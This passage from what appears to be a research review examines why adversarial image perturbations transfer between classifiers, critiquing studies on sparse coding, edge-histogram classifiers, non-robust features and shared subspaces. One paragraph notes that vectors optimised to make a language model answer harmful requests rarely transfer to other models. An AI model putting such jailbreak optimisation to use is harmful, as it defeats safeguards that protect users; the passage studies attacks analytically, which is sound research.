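Weitzner and Giryes could allow each network to respond to only some of the weak directions, depending on its architecture and training. Attacks would then transfer between networks that respond to the same directions. This version fits the measurements, and it could also be consistent with the sparse-coding classifier's resistance to attacks made using convolutional networks. But the dictionary would then give only a list of possible weaknesses, and predicting which ones two networks share would require a theory of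 what networks learn.

The revised version still makes a testable prediction. If we average the perturbations that many networks produce for the same image, the result should lie along the weak directions of the image's atoms more than the individual perturbations do, because averaging would cancel much of what is peculiar to each network. Weitzner and Giryes analysed one network's perturbations at a time, which can't separate the shared part from the part specific to that network.

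### Classifiers that receive only edge histograms

Classifiers that don't learn their features provide another test of whether the weakness is in the images. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* used histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). HOG converts an image to greyscale, divides it into small cells and records the strength of each cell's edges in several directions.

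The study enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64 × 64 pixels and computed attacks on VGG16. It trained four classical classifiers and a small neural network on the histograms of clean images. For comparison, it also tested the attacks on AlexNet, a convolutional network that takes pixels as input.

With the best histogram settings and a perturbation limit of 4/255, FGSM lowered the accuracy of a kernel SVM, which can learn curved boundaries, from 86.2% to 59.8%. It lowered a nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy from 71.6% to 59.7% and the small network's from 64.8% to 45.2%. AlexNet's accuracy fell from 90% to about 77%. Relative to their original accuracy, the histogram classifiers lost 17% to 31% and AlexNet lost 14%. The study concludes that vulnerability is a fundamental property of image classification systems, which would be evidence that the cause lies in the data.

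However, the study didn't test random noise with the same norm as the adversarial perturbations. Edge histograms may be sensitive to any fine texture, because even weak noise creates edges in a smooth area such as a clear sky. Without a random-noise control, the losses can't show that the classifiers share VGG16's weaknesses.

The losses are also hard to interpret because the classifiers appear to have learned from clean versions of the same images. The study attacked the training set, and AlexNet's 90% accuracy on clean images matches its training accuracy rather than its 84% test accuracy. The next table uses simpler histogram settings, for which the study also reports cross-validated accuracy on images left out of training.

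| Classifier | Clean images left out of training | Clean images | PGD, 4/255 | FGSM, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 26.9% | 54.3% | 37.0% | 30.4% |
| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 23.4% | 20.8% |
| Linear SVM | 41.3% | 42.0% | 32.5% | 27.4% |
| Kernel SVM | 33.4% | 74.3% | 43.2% | 31.0% |

The nearest-neighbour classifier labels an image by a vote among the three most similar training images. A clean training image is its own nearest neighbour, so it contributes one correct vote, an advantage that almost any perturbation could remove. The classifier was still more accurate on training images perturbed with FGSM than on unseen clean images, and the kernel SVM was about equally accurate on both. Most of both classifiers' loss in accuracy could therefore come from disturbing memorised examples. The linear SVM had memorised very little and still lost about 15 percentage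 points, so it provides the best evidence of transfer in this study.

### Why FGSM can transfer better than PGD

The study attributes FGSM's advantage over PGD to overfitting and calls it a reversal of the usual order, but FGSM can also have the advantage in attacks between neural networks. AlexNet's accuracy was 77% under FGSM and 83% under PGD, and in the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, FGSM fooled all seven other ordinary networks more often than I-FGSM did.

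A simpler explanation is that FGSM perturbations usually have a larger ℓ2 norm than PGD perturbations. FGSM produces about the largest ℓ2 norm that an ℓ∞ budget allows. With PGD, a value can end up anywhere within the budget if its gradient changes sign between steps. If a third of the values finished evenly spread over the allowed range and the rest at its limits, the PGD perturbation's ℓ2 norm would be 88% of FGSM's.

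The difference may be greater in the benchmark. I-FGSM takes ten steps of 1.6/255 there, so a value reaches 16/255 only if its gradient has the same sign at every step. One step in the opposite direction leaves it at 12.8/255. Momentum makes the steps more consistent and so tends to lengthen the perturbation, which may partly explain why MI-FGSM transfers better.

Attacks with the same nominal ε can reduce accuracy by very different amounts. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026), an ordinary network trained on MNIST lost 23.2 percentage points of accuracy under FGSM. It lost only 5.5 points under an attack that scales the gradient so that its largest entry equals ε, which leaves most pixels almost unchanged. Both attacks take a single step, so the result doesn't directly compare FGSM with PGD.

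In the edge-histogram study, the average cosine similarity between clean and attacked images at 8/255 was 0.831 for FGSM and 0.832 for PGD. This seems to contradict the explanation above, because it suggests that the two attacks' perturbations are nearly equal in length. But these similarities can't describe ordinary pixel values. If an image's pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5, no perturbation within 8/255 can lower the similarity below 0.998. Scaling both attacks to the same ℓ2 norm would show whether FGSM has any advantage beyond the length of its perturbations.

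### Features that help to predict labels

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed a different cause, which lies in the data. They argue that images contain "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the correct label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Training a network only for accuracy encourages it to use these features, even if people can't see them.

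The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" started with targeted attacks. The researchers perturbed each photograph until a network gave it a chosen wrong label, such as "cat" for a photograph of a dog, and then added it to a new training set under that label. To a person, the images looked mislabelled. A new network trained on them nevertheless classified ordinary test photographs far better than chance, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class.

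Attacks then transfer because separate networks learn the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training several architectures on relabelled images. The architectures that learned more from these images were fooled more often by attacks computed on the original network.

In both this explanation and the sparse-coding one, networks acquire shared weaknesses from shared images, but the two differ on the role of labels. Two atoms can be near-duplicates whatever the labels are, and the basic version of Dict-Attack follows the dictionary's weakest direction without using class information. A network trained on images relabelled after that attack should learn nothing about real cats. Ilyas and colleagues' result therefore doesn't fit an attack that merely disrupts the code, though it could fit the classification version of Dict-Attack.

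The two explanations also make different predictions about new labels. Relabelling the same photographs for a different task would leave the dictionary's weak directions unchanged but change which patterns help to predict the labels. Li, Pan and colleagues compared two labels with ten on CIFAR-10 and showed that labels affect fragility, but their comparison doesn't show whether labels also change which directions are dangerous.

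Non-robust features can also explain more easily why attacks transfer between some networks and not others, because each network may learn a different subset of them. They would explain Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon's finding that slightly robust networks are better sources of transferable attacks if those networks keep features that many networks use and drop the most fragile ones.

### Attacks that fool only one network

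Preetum Nakkiran showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) that an attack can work without using patterns that help predict labels. He changed PGD so that each perturbation fooled one network while a group of separately trained networks still gave the correct label. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with these perturbations, the new network learned nothing useful for classifying ordinary photographs.

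Some attacks fool one network but not others trained on the same images. These attacks exploit flaws in that network's weights. Neither non-robust features nor weak directions of a shared dictionary explain them well, because a perturbation along directions that make every accurate classifier fragile should have fooled the other networks too.

Nakkiran designed his attack not to transfer, so its existence doesn't show how much of an ordinary perturbation works only on the network it was made on. The low transfer rates of plain PGD suggest that much of it may. An ordinary perturbation could combine a part that exploits features common to many networks with a larger part that is specific to its source network. Image transformations, momentum and ensembles would then improve transfer by strengthening the common part.

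### Shared subspaces and similar functions

Tramèr and colleagues explain transfer by the number of directions in which a perturbation can fool a network. They found that adversarial perturbations span a continuous subspace of about 25 dimensions, and that larger subspaces are more likely to intersect between two networks, so that some perturbations fool both.

Two randomly oriented 25-dimensional subspaces of a space with hundreds of dimensions meet only at the origin, so chance alone wouldn't produce such an intersection. It could come from a dictionary's weak directions, differences between class averages, or non-robust features. The intersection would support the sparse-coding explanation only if it matched the dictionary's weak directions more closely than its strong ones.

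Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between different models' decision boundaries and found them close in arbitrary directions, not only adversarial ones. This suggests the models are more broadly similar than the sparse-coding explanation requires. If two models have nearly the same boundaries everywhere, attacks transfer along both strong and weak directions. But similar boundaries aren't inevitable. Tramèr and colleagues derived conditions on the data that guarantee transfer between simple models, and gave examples where attacks don't transfer.

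Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, take the idea of similar functions to its limit. They consider two networks that give the same output for every input but represent the inputs differently. The first computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation and w holds the output weights. For any invertible matrix Q, the second network uses

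φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw

The two matrices cancel, so w̃ · φ̃(x) = w · φ(x). Any perturbation of x therefore has the same effect on both networks.

The result is different if the attacker adds a perturbation δ directly to the internal representation. Adding δ changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. If Q is a random rotation or reflection in H dimensions, the best ℓ2 attack on the first network has an average effect of zero on the second. Its typical effect is 1/√H of the original, or about 4% for H = 512, and it is as likely to help as to harm. Attacks on the superposition task can transfer even between networks whose activations don't match.

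Gupta and colleagues tested this on ten ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. They took 20 images from one class and looked for a single perturbation that would make a network assign them all to a chosen class. Pixel perturbations worked on other networks about as well as on the source network, or slightly less well. Perturbations of internal layers transferred much less, though those at the first layer transferred better than those at later layers. Language models showed a similar split. Earlier research had found that adversarial text can transfer between models, but Gupta and colleagues found that sequences of vectors optimised to make one model answer harmful requests rarely worked on another.

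The conditions of the image test favoured transfer, because all ten networks had the same architecture and the ℓ∞ budgets were large, from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest budget is about eight times the 8/255 that Weitzner and Giryes use.

The proof explains why attackers need to perturb something that both networks take as input. It doesn't explain why real networks respond the same way to a perturbed image, because it assumes they agree on every possible input. Training only encourages them to agree on images like those in the training set. Weitzner and Giryes's dictionary is one reason the agreement might extend further, but near-zero gradient alignment among ordinary networks suggests that it often doesn't extend far.
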